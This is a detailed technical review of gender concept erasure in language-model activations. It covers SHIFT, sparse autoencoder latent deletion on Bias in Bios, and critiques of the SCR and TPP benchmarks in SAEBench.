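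Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) introduced Obliviator in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. It moves further from the original dimensions by passing the codes through a series of newly trained encoders, each of which reduces the codes' statistical dependence on gender and is designed to preserve their other information. Akbari and colleagues found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover protected attributes after several earlier non-linear methods, including ones that retrain the language model. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input, so researchers can't simply put an edited code back into the language model to see what changes.

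In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) count TaCo and Obliviator among the methods with limited guarantees, so it is uncertain whether they remove an attribute or just make it harder to recover. Their method trains an encoder to produce a code independent of gender, and a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from that code and the person's gender. They prove that if the code is fully independent and the reconstruction is perfect, no probe can recover gender from the code and no other information is lost. On Bias in Bios, the method preserved more information about occupation than Obliviator did at a given level of gender leakage.

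The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything worth preserving. This is not true of biographies, where occupation alone predicts gender better than chance. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that small departures from independence do only a little harm. But when occupation reveals gender, no method can erase gender and still completely preserve occupation.

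## Deleting gender features from a profession classifier

Most of the methods described so far train a classifier to predict gender and use it to decide what to edit. This fails when gender and the task label always coincide in the training data. If every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, the gender classifier and the profession classifier learn from identical labels, so erasing whatever the gender classifier uses would erase profession too.

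Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for this situation. It uses the gradient of the profession classifier's loss to find the SAE latents that the classifier relies on. People then look at what each latent responds to and decide whether it is relevant to profession. The gradient calculation uses no gender labels, so people alone judge which latents represent gender.

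### A classifier that learned gender

Marks and colleagues took two sets of biographies from Bias in Bios. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses. The test set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. SHIFT may use only the training set.

The classifier is a linear head on top of a frozen language model, Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 70 million parameters. For each biography, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of the fifth layer over all the words, then trained the head on these averages with logistic regression. They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Gemma-2-2B.

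On the test set, the Pythia classifier named the right profession for 61.9% of people. If "nurse" is read as "woman" and "professor" as "man", its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. These two numbers also show how it did on each kind of biography. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. For a female professor or a male nurse, every answer is right about exactly one of the two. With four groups of equal size, it follows that, in percent,

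accuracy on the combinations seen in training = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50,

accuracy on the unseen combinations = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50.

The classifier was about 99.3% accurate on male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% accurate on female professors and male nurses. It did about equally badly on the latter two groups, since the worst group's accuracy was 24.4%. If tested only on biographies like those in the training set, the classifier would have appeared almost perfect.

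### Scoring latents by their effect on the profession loss

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Score every SAE latent by the estimated effect of zeroing it on the classifier's loss, and keep the latents with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Zero the irrelevant ones whenever the language model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear head on the same training set, using the edited model's activations.

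The loss is −log P(correct profession). Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero and ten steps, to estimate how much zeroing each latent would change this loss. This estimate is the latent's score. A positive score means that the latent helps the classifier, because zeroing it would raise the loss. They added up each latent's scores over the words of a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the latents whose average was above 0.1 in absolute value. They also tried attribution patching, which takes less compute but underestimated effects in the model's earliest layers.

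A small example shows why these scores can't separate gender from profession. Suppose one latent, g, is 1 if a biography contains words like "she", and another, p, is 1 if it contains words about nursing. Each is 0 otherwise. The head computes 2g + p − 1.5 and predicts "nurse" if the result is positive. In the training set, g and p are both 1 for every nurse and both 0 for every professor. For a nurse, zeroing g raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.97, and zeroing p raises it to 0.47. Both latents help the classifier, and g scores higher only because the head gives it more weight.

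Suppose a person recognises g as gender and zeroes it. The outputs then change as follows:

| Biography | Original output | After zeroing g | After retraining the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Male nurse | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Female professor | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Male professor | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Zeroing g makes the outputs independent of gender, but the classifier now labels everyone a professor, and accuracy is still 50%. This happens because the constant −1.5 was chosen for a head that could also use g. Retraining the head in step 4 moves the threshold and makes every answer correct, even though the training set still contains no male nurses or female professors.

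### Deciding which latents to cut

In Pythia, 67 latents passed the threshold, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. In Gemma, they cut 43 of 46. They inspected the latents on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages that activate a latent most strongly and the words whose probability the latent changes. The passages came from a general text corpus, so this step required no further biographies or labels.

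According to Marks and colleagues, many of the 67 latents detect gendered pronouns or names, while a few respond to nursing, science or academia. They deleted one that responds to words about women in women's biographies and makes words like "husband" and "née" more likely, but kept one that responds to "RN", "nurse" and related words.

Marks and colleagues asked annotators to rate the interpretability of latents and neurons from 0 to 100. The 30 latents with the largest effects on the profession classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random latents and 62.3 for the latents most important for grammatical agreement. The top neurons for the profession classifier averaged 36.0. The annotators were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have given different ratings.

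Marks and colleagues say that one advantage of SHIFT is that it doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance. This experiment doesn't test that, because the researchers who judged the latents had built the dataset and knew that gender was the problem. A stronger test would give the 67 latents to people who know only that the classifier is supposed to recognise professions. They would probably question a latent for "husband", but they might miss a subtler signal.

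The 55 latents are also an incomplete list of where Pythia represents gender. The researchers were looking for anything irrelevant to profession, and they saw only latents that this classifier used, so they would have missed any latent that represents gender but has little effect on the profession loss.

### Results

The table shows accuracies on the test set in percent. The ideal value for gender is 50.

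| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents zeroed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
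| Latents selected by effect on gender predictions | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons selected by effect on gender predictions | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Keyword similarities | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT zeroes 55 latents in Pythia, which raises profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% and worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%. Retraining the head brings these to 93.1% and 89.0%. Marks and colleagues say on their project page that this matches the performance of training on balanced data. Average accuracy does match in both models, but Pythia's worst-group accuracy is still 2.9 points lower.

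The gender column measures how closely the profession classifier's answers follow gender. It doesn't measure whether a new probe could recover gender from the edited codes, which is how the previous section judged erasure. The results therefore show that the classifier stopped using gender, not that Pythia's activations no longer contain it. The retrained head mostly didn't rely on gender, even though it was trained on data in which gender predicts the label perfectly. This is some indirect evidence that gender was no longer the easiest signal to use.

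Before retraining, the Gemma classifier behaved like the one in the small example. Its gender accuracy was already close to 50%, but its profession accuracy was only 76.0%. The three figures imply that it classified about 99% of one unseen group correctly and 50% of the other. It probably predicted one profession too often, as the example's classifier did, and retraining corrected this.

Gemma's original result is also worse than a typical classifier's would have been, because Marks and colleagues used the layer whose classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. Many layers supported equally accurate classifiers on the training distribution, so they consulted the balanced data for this one choice. For Pythia, they chose the layer by accuracy on data like the training set.

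In the random control, the researchers zeroed the same number of randomly selected latents, and almost nothing changed. This shows that the gradient scores found latents that matter to the classifier, but it is a weak test of the human judgement because most of an SAE's latents are inactive on any given biography. Testing the judgement would require zeroing 55 latents drawn at random from the 67, which would include, on average, 45 of the 55 that the researchers cut. Most of the improvement might therefore come from removing most of the latents the classifier had relied on and retraining it on the rest, though this depends on whether the random draw spared the most influential gender latents.

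### Human judgement compared with gender labels

Marks and colleagues compared their own choices with an automatic method that had more information. This method zeroed the 55 latents (43 in Gemma) with the largest effects on gender accuracy in the balanced data, where gender and profession are unrelated. They call this a skyline, a result that SHIFT could be expected to approach but not beat.

In Pythia, both selections gave a profession accuracy of 88.5%, but SHIFT had higher worst-group accuracy, 76.0% against 62.9%. In Gemma, the automatic selection was better on both measures. Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT identifies the best, or nearly the best, latents to remove.

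This comparison can't show much, because any two selections of 55 latents from the same 67 must have at least 43 in common, and in Gemma the overlap is at least 40 out of 43. The selections differ mainly in the few latents they leave alone. People kept those that seemed to concern a profession, while the automatic rule kept those with the smallest effects on gender predictions, whether or not they helped predict profession.

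The worst-group accuracy of 62.9% is also doubtful. By the formula above, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% imply an average of 84.2% on the two unseen combinations. If one of them were at 62.9%, the other would need 105.5%. The worst group can't be one seen in training either, since those two groups average 92.8%. The 62.9% probably comes from a different sample or run than the other two figures, so SHIFT's 13-point lead in Pythia may not be real.

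The keyword method is a competitive alternative to SHIFT. It computes how similar a biography's code is to the codes of 20 words, ten related to nursing ("triage", "clinic") and ten to academia ("tenure", "sabbatical"), and trains a linear classifier on these 20 numbers alone. It requires no SAE and no inspection of latents, but someone has to specify what the classifier should use. In Gemma, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 50.0% for SHIFT before retraining and 92.9% after. The comparison with retrained SHIFT is fairer because the keyword method also trains its classifier on the new representation.

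### Gender as a matter of single words

Critics who repeated the Pythia experiment argue that the task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Ten of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues cut belong to the SAE on the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each word and has not yet combined it with its context. This SAE uses about three latents per word on average, so its latents can do little more than recognise particular words. The critics zeroed different parts of the list and obtained these accuracies, in percent:

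| Latents zeroed | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 in the embedding layer | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 in later layers | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |

The ten word-level latents account for most of the improvement. The effects of the two groups of latents overlap, raising profession accuracy by about 24 and 22 points separately but by only 27 together. This makes sense because later layers compute their activations from the embeddings, so removing the signal for "she" there weakens the later latents that depend on it. Many of the 55 latents are therefore probably successive stages in processing the same few words, rather than separate places where the model stores gender.

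The critics then left out SAEs. They deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the male professors and female nurses. Using activations from Pythia's layer 1, it reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. After the same deletions, a classifier trained directly on a different model's averaged word embeddings reached 92.7%, using no computation from that model beyond looking up word vectors.

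Averaging helps explain why this is so easy. The classifier receives the mean over all words, and a biography typically uses its subject's pronoun many times, so the pronoun makes a large and consistent contribution to the mean. Words such as "patient" or "university" do too. The task doesn't require understanding how the words relate to each other.

Deleting words does not always work as well as SHIFT. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting words gave a profession accuracy of only 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. A researcher without balanced data might not have known to choose layer 1. Someone also has to know that gender is the problem before deleting "she" and "he", whereas SHIFT can in principle reveal an unexpected signal. In this case, however, a gradient score for each input word would probably have revealed the gender signal too.

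The deletions are also unlikely to have removed all information about gender, since Jourdan and colleagues found that a classifier could predict it from the weaker cues left after more thorough edits. A profession classifier can apparently ignore these cues when words about nursing and academia are easier to use. Even the nearly unbiased classifiers in this experiment may therefore use codes from which gender can be predicted.

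The critics write that their results show Bias in Bios to be a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. They would like to see SHIFT compared with simpler methods on tasks where a classifier must rely on something the model has worked out from context, such as whether a statement is deceptive. Later studies have used harder datasets, and one line of work has automated the human judgement to score SAEs.

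### Training SAEs on similar text

SHIFT can remove only signals that an SAE has latents for. Any other signal remains in the error term, which people can't interpret. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to reduce this problem by specialising general SAEs for Pythia-70M. They used five biographies as examples to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the model's training corpus, then trained the SAEs further on that text. At the same activation threshold, 908 latents were active in the specialised version, compared with 602 in the general one.

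They also tested a smaller dictionary, keeping only the first 4,096 of each SAE's 32,768 latents. They compared this truncated version with one they trained further on the retrieved text. All figures are percentages.

| SAEs | Profession, latents zeroed | Worst group, latents zeroed | Profession, head retrained | Worst group, head retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 76.0 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
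| Specialised | 90.2 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 89.5 |
| General, truncated | 80.5 | 48.6 | 80.0 | 57.1 |
| Truncated, then specialised | 89.6 | 78.8 | 93.2 | 88.5 |

The main result is a rise in worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining, but specialised SAEs may not be responsible for all of it. Muhamed and colleagues ranked the latents by their effect on gender accuracy in balanced data instead of asking people to judge them. They then tried removing between 1 and 200 and chose the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. However, the figures for the general SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained using human judgement and a fixed list of 55 latents. The comparison therefore changes the SAEs, the selection rule and the number of latents at the same time. The new selection rule also requires the balanced labels that SHIFT was designed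 to do without.

The worst-group accuracy of 88.5% is slightly too high to fit the other results. A profession accuracy of 90.2% and the reported gender accuracy of 53.4% imply an average of 86.8% on the unseen combinations, and the worst group's accuracy can't exceed that average. The discrepancy is small enough that it could come from measuring the groups on different samples. After retraining, specialisation adds a negligible half point to worst-group accuracy.

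The benefit looks larger for the truncated SAEs, where worst-group accuracy after retraining rises from 57.1% to 88.5%. However, discarding seven eighths of a dictionary leaves latents that were never trained to reconstruct activations without the rest, so further training would probably have helped even on ordinary text. Muhamed and colleagues describe the truncated SAE as a worst case in which the relevant latents may be missing, and SHIFT does fail in that case. Retraining the head didn't help there, because the head could still use gender information that no latent captured.

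### Neurons or SAE latents

SHIFT's case for using SAEs depends on neurons being too hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues first planned to run SHIFT with neurons as well, but abandoned this because they could interpret essentially none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to words containing capital letters or numbers, so they could not tell whether it was related to gender or profession.

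Marks and colleagues therefore selected neurons automatically by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, and set 55 of them to their averages. This raised Pythia's worst-group accuracy to only 41.5%. Replacing 43 neurons in Gemma lowered its worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. They explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession. Another possible reason is that gender is spread over many more than 55 neurons. The experiment matched the number of units removed and did not test whether removing several hundred neurons would have worked better. Muhamed and colleagues describe trying up to 200, but their table contains the same three figures for neurons as the original paper.

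In a second comparison, Marks and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces a behaviour. They call such a set, with the connections between its units, a circuit. For a circuit C, let m(C) be the model's average performance on the task when every unit outside C is set to its average value, and let m(∅) be the performance when all units are. If m(M) is the performance of the full model, then

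faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A value of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. On subject-verb agreement, about 100 SAE latents and error terms explained most of Pythia's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. For Gemma, the same levels took about 500 latents and error terms and about 50,000 neurons.

Arora and colleagues showed in 2026 that this difference comes largely from the choice of neurons. In the earlier comparison, a neuron is any coordinate of a layer's output. A feed-forward layer also has hidden activations, which it computes before mixing them into its output, and concepts seem to line up better with those, as described above.

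Arora and colleagues repeated the verb agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B with these hidden neurons, building circuits from 300 pairs of sentences and testing them on 40 others. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. With RelP, the attribution method introduced earlier, the two were about the same size. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's ability to choose the right verb. Hidden neurons also did well when the scores used a baseline of zero instead of a second sentence, as they do in SHIFT.

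This refutes the argument that researchers need SAEs because neuron circuits are inevitably too large. SAEs also have drawbacks that neurons avoid. Marks and colleagues had to train each of their Pythia SAEs on about 2 billion tokens, and every SAE leaves an error term. If that term matters to the classifier, a person can't judge whether it represents gender. A neuron circuit has no error term because it uses the model's own activations.

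However, SHIFT also requires people to understand each unit, and they may not be able to even when the circuit is small. Arora and colleagues studied how the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations mostly altered the model's answers as expected. But a person running SHIFT would have to judge the other 234 neurons as well. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

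The low ratings that annotators gave to neurons don't show that this kind of editing needs SAEs either, because those neurons were coordinates of layer outputs rather than hidden neurons. Nobody seems to have repeated SHIFT on the biographies with hidden neurons. Such a test would show whether people can recognise the gender neurons and whether removing them leaves information about profession intact. If it succeeded, it would remove the main evidence that this kind of editing needs SAEs. If it failed, SAE features would still be easier to interpret than neurons, although deleting a short list of words from these biographies would work nearly as well.

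## Scoring whether the selected features isolate gender

In SHIFT, people read the latents and decided which ones concerned gender, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned the procedure into two automatic tests. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much a biased profession classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents for one category and checks whether probes for other categories still work. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes both tests in a benchmark of eight measures and applies it to more than 200 SAEs.

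### The attribution score

Both tests rank latents with the help of a linear probe. A gender probe computes F(x) = P · x + c from the activation vector x, where P contains its weights, and predicts "woman" if F is positive. Substituting the SAE's decomposition, x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε, gives

F = Σᵢ fᵢ(vᵢ · P) + P · (b + ε) + c.

F is linear in fᵢ, with the same slope vᵢ · P for every biography. If a latent's activation changes from fᵢ to fᵢ* and everything else stays fixed, F changes by (fᵢ* − fᵢ)(vᵢ · P), so attribution patching involves no approximation here.

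Karvonen and colleagues use the difference between the latent's average activation for women and for men:

Iᵢ = (vᵢ · P)(average fᵢ for women − average fᵢ for men).

Apart from the contribution of the error term ε, these scores add up to the difference between the probe's average outputs for women and men. For example, let a probe with weights (2, 1) read a code with two dimensions, which an SAE with three latents reconstructs perfectly:

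| Latent responds to | Direction vᵢ | vᵢ · P | Average for women | Average for men | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" and "her" | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Nursing | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Common words | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Without the constants, the average output is 9.8 for women and 6.7 for men. The difference of 3.1 is the sum of the three scores, and zeroing the pronoun latent reduces it to 0.3. Gradient × input would rank the latent for common words first because it adds 6 to every output. That latent's attribution score is zero because it adds the same 6 for women and men.

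Like the covariance method, the score gives zero to the pure-noise dimension of the noise-cancelling code, because that dimension has the same average for both genders. But it also gives zero to a latent that holds a second copy of the gender information if the probe gives that latent no weight, and to a latent that predicts gender only in combination with another latent.

The calculation is exact only if the probe and the SAE are at the same layer. Otherwise, there are nonlinear operations between them, so the derivative varies with the input and the score becomes an estimate with the errors of ordinary attribution patching. Even at the same layer, the score predicts the change in F, not the change in accuracy, which depends on the number of biographies for which F changes sign.

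### Spurious correlation removal

For each pair of professions, SCR works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on biographies in which gender predicts profession perfectly, such as those of male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a separate probe to predict gender, and rank the latents by the absolute value of their attribution scores.
3. Zero the top N latents.
4. Measure the old classifier's accuracy on balanced biographies, without retraining it.

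The result is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base and A_abl are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the deletion, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means that the deletion closed the whole gap. In the SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M, the three accuracies were 61.9%, 88.5% and 93.0%, which gives 26.6/31.1, or about 0.86.

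For Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives only 0.30, mainly because the deletion left the classifier's threshold in the wrong place. In the small SHIFT example with latents g and p, the same problem would produce an SCR score of 0, although setting g to its average of 0.5 would make every answer correct. SCR can therefore give a low score to an SAE that isolates gender well, because the test sets latents to zero without adjusting the classifier's threshold.

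The test doesn't always remove gender, either. Karvonen and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, for biased classifiers before the deletion and after the best deletion with any SAE:

| Model and professions | Gender before | Profession before | Gender after | Profession after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 77 | 72 | 52 | 91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 86 | 63 | 53 | 88 |
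| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 64 | 86 | 83 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 69 | 80 | 94 | 55 |

The Gemma classifiers had mostly learned profession, so removing gender could improve them only a little. Karvonen and colleagues instead deleted profession latents and measured the improvement in predicting gender. A high score on Gemma therefore shows that a few latents hold much of the profession signal, not that the selected features isolate gender. The balance between the two signals also depended on how they trained the classifier. With large training batches, the Gemma classifier's gender accuracy was below 55%.

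The SAEBench paper uses removing gender as its example and doesn't say which pairs, if any, ran in the opposite direction. Its main results come from Gemma-2-2B. It uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the reviews, the unwanted signal is whether the review is positive, so an SCR score averaged over both datasets is only partly about gender.

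### Gender left in the activations

A new probe might still predict gender after a deletion with an SCR score of 1, for the same reason as in the code that stores gender twice. Karvonen and colleagues don't train such a probe on the edited activations in either paper.

SAEBench's procedure also always leaves some information in place. After zeroing the latents, it adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back so that the edit changes only the chosen latents. This makes the comparison between SAEs cleaner, but it also restores any gender information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues call zeroing a strong test of whether a small set of latents captures a concept completely, though it tests this only to the extent that the old classifier depends on the concept.

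SCR needs only stored activations and doesn't run the language model's later layers on the edited ones. After 22 minutes of setup, it takes about six minutes per SAE on one graphics card. But because the later layers don't run, the score can't show whether the deletion would change how the model itself writes about women and men.

### Targeted probe perturbation

TPP doesn't require two correlated labels, so it works with any dataset that has several classes. For each class, it trains a probe to separate that class from the rest and finds the latents with the highest attribution scores. It then deletes these latents and measures every probe's accuracy. An SAE scores well if deleting a class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe but not the others.

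In SAEBench, the classes are five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories. None of them is a protected attribute. A high TPP score may be a reason to trust an SAE in general, but it is not direct evidence that the SAE's gender latents are separate from its profession latents.

The two papers define the score differently. Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the deletion of the latents for class i. The 2024 definition is

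S = max over i = j of (Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ) − max over i ≠ j of (Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ),

while SAEBench replaces both maxima with means. As printed, both formulas give a good SAE a negative score, because accuracy falls when the deletion works. The following invented example gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Deleted latents | Architect probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 40 | 5 | 5 |
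| Attorney | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Dentist | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Accuracy falls by an average of 30 points for the intended probes and 5.8 for the others, so the SAEBench formula gives −0.24. The 2024 formula gives −0.15, because the maximum of several negative numbers is the one closest to zero. If the 2024 formula is meant to compare falls in accuracy, it gives 40 − 10 = 30 points, or 0.30, and ignores how poorly the dentist latents did. Using means is better because they include every class.

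SAEBench's software reverses the sign, as shown by a results file for a Matryoshka SAE on Hugging Face. On the professions, deleting ten latents lowered the intended probes' accuracy by 0.386 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.122, and the file records the difference as a score of +0.264.

### Human and model judges

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version of SCR that is closer to SHIFT. They ranked latents by their attribution to the biased classifier, then used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to identify the ones unrelated to the task. For each latent, they gave Claude the five passages that activated the latent most strongly and the five words the latent promoted most, and Claude rated the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. Claude often gave related latents a 0, so the researchers counted a 1 as related, although the instructions reserved that rating for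 latents with no directly related passage.

To check Claude's ratings, the researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and revised the instructions where their labels differed from Claude's. After the revisions, Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, these values correspond to total agreement of 72% and 79%. They may be too high if the final comparison used the same examples as the revisions.

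Karvonen and colleagues also report that SAEs' scores with and without Claude's filter correlate at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. SAEs that score well with the filter usually score well without it, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the filter out when ranking SAEs, as SAEBench does. The correlations don't measure how often a person would accept a selected latent, or validate any particular list of gender latents.

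The filter prevented the relatively high TPP score that an untrained SAE for Gemma got without it. About 9,000 of that SAE's latents were active at once, almost four times the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

### SAE types, sparsity and the number of deletions

The SAEs in these comparisons differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. Standard SAEs use a penalty during training, TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs also train smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages the first latents to represent general concepts.

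In the 2024 experiments on Gemma-2-2B, TopK and JumpReLU clearly beat standard SAEs on both tests. SCR scores peaked when roughly 20 to 100 latents were active at a time. On Pythia-70M, deleting latents from a single TopK SAE raised the accuracy of a professor–nurse classifier from 59% to 90%. Using standard SAEs throughout the first layers, as SHIFT did, gave an accuracy of 88%.

SAEBench compared SAEs with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both SCR and TPP at typical sparsities of 40 to 200 active latents, but their SCR advantage didn't appear on the smaller Pythia-160M. Unlike SCR scores, TPP scores were highest with more than 400 active latents, so the two tests favour different SAEs even though both are meant to measure isolation.

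SCR scores fell with dictionary size for most SAE types but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that latents split as the dictionary grows. For example, one latent for feminine words might become separate latents for "she", "her" and women's names. Deleting a fixed number of latents would then remove less of the gender signal.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both tests five times on several published SAEs. These are the average scores by number of deleted latents:

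| SAE and test | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents, SCR | 0.132 | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents, SCR | 0.048 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents, SCR | 0.045 | 0.121 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents, TPP | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents, TPP | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.094 | 0.157 | 0.345 |
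| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents, TPP | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.127 |

At the best of these SCR scores, the deletion closed about two fifths of the gap. The smaller Gemma dictionary scores much higher than the larger one with ten deletions, but slightly lower with 100. This fits the splitting explanation, though SAEBench found that most dictionary types still scored lower as width increased when it varied the number of deletions. The smaller dictionary's score falls after 50 deletions, probably because the additional latents also carry information that the classifier needs.

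The Matryoshka SAE in the Hugging Face file shows this trade-off on TPP. Increasing the number of deletions from 10 to 500 lowers its score on the professions from 0.264 to 0.090. The intended probes are already near chance accuracy, so they lose only a little more, while the loss on the other probes triples to 0.376. On the product categories, the same increase raises the score from 0.140 to 0.339.

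### Ensembles

A single SAE finds only some of the directions in a model's activations, so Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight SAEs for Pythia-70M in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*. In naive bagging, the SAEs start from different random weights and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. In boosting, each SAE trains on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. They compared each ensemble with a single expanded SAE that had as many latents as the whole ensemble. The table gives the SCR scores after 20 deletions, with 95% confidence intervals.

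| Professions | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 ± 0.014 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 ± 0.005 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.013 ± 0.011 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 ± 0.009 | 0.014 ± 0.002 | 0.045 ± 0.014 |
| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.003 ± 0.005 | 0.029 ± 0.003 |

Naive bagging does badly because it duplicates latents. If each of the eight SAEs has its own latent for "she", deleting one removes only an eighth of the signal, and 20 deletions remove just two or three latents per SAE. Boosting produces fewer duplicates and has the highest average for every pair, but its intervals always overlap with the expanded SAE's.

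All of these scores are small. Closing 6.6% of a 31-point gap would raise accuracy by two points. Gadgil and colleagues write that they trained the modified classifier after the deletion, whereas SAEBench keeps the original classifier, so their scores may not be comparable with the others.

### The 2026 audit

Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, partly because the scores are noisy. When a researcher runs SCR once on each of two SAEs and deletes ten latents, the scores must differ by about 0.031 to be distinguishable from noise. With 500 deletions, the threshold is 0.086. For TPP with 50 deletions, it is 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

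The scores can also get worse as an SAE trains. Chanin followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 deletions, both scores declined. With ten deletions, SCR declined for two of the four SAEs. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores improved with training on average, and used this as a check that the tests worked.

The most serious evidence against SCR comes from synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and constructed one perfect SAE, whose 4,096 latents matched true directions and had the correct activations. With ten latents deleted, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. Across the trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR and how well the latents matched the true directions was +0.65 with ten deletions, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Fixing the number of deletions may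 be part of the problem, because if an SAE keeps an attribute in one latent, 499 of the 500 deletions can only remove something else.

An SAE could match the true directions well on average and still represent gender badly, so a weak correlation alone wouldn't prove that SCR fails to measure isolation. The result for the perfect SAE is stronger evidence, because that SAE isolates every attribute in the test by construction.

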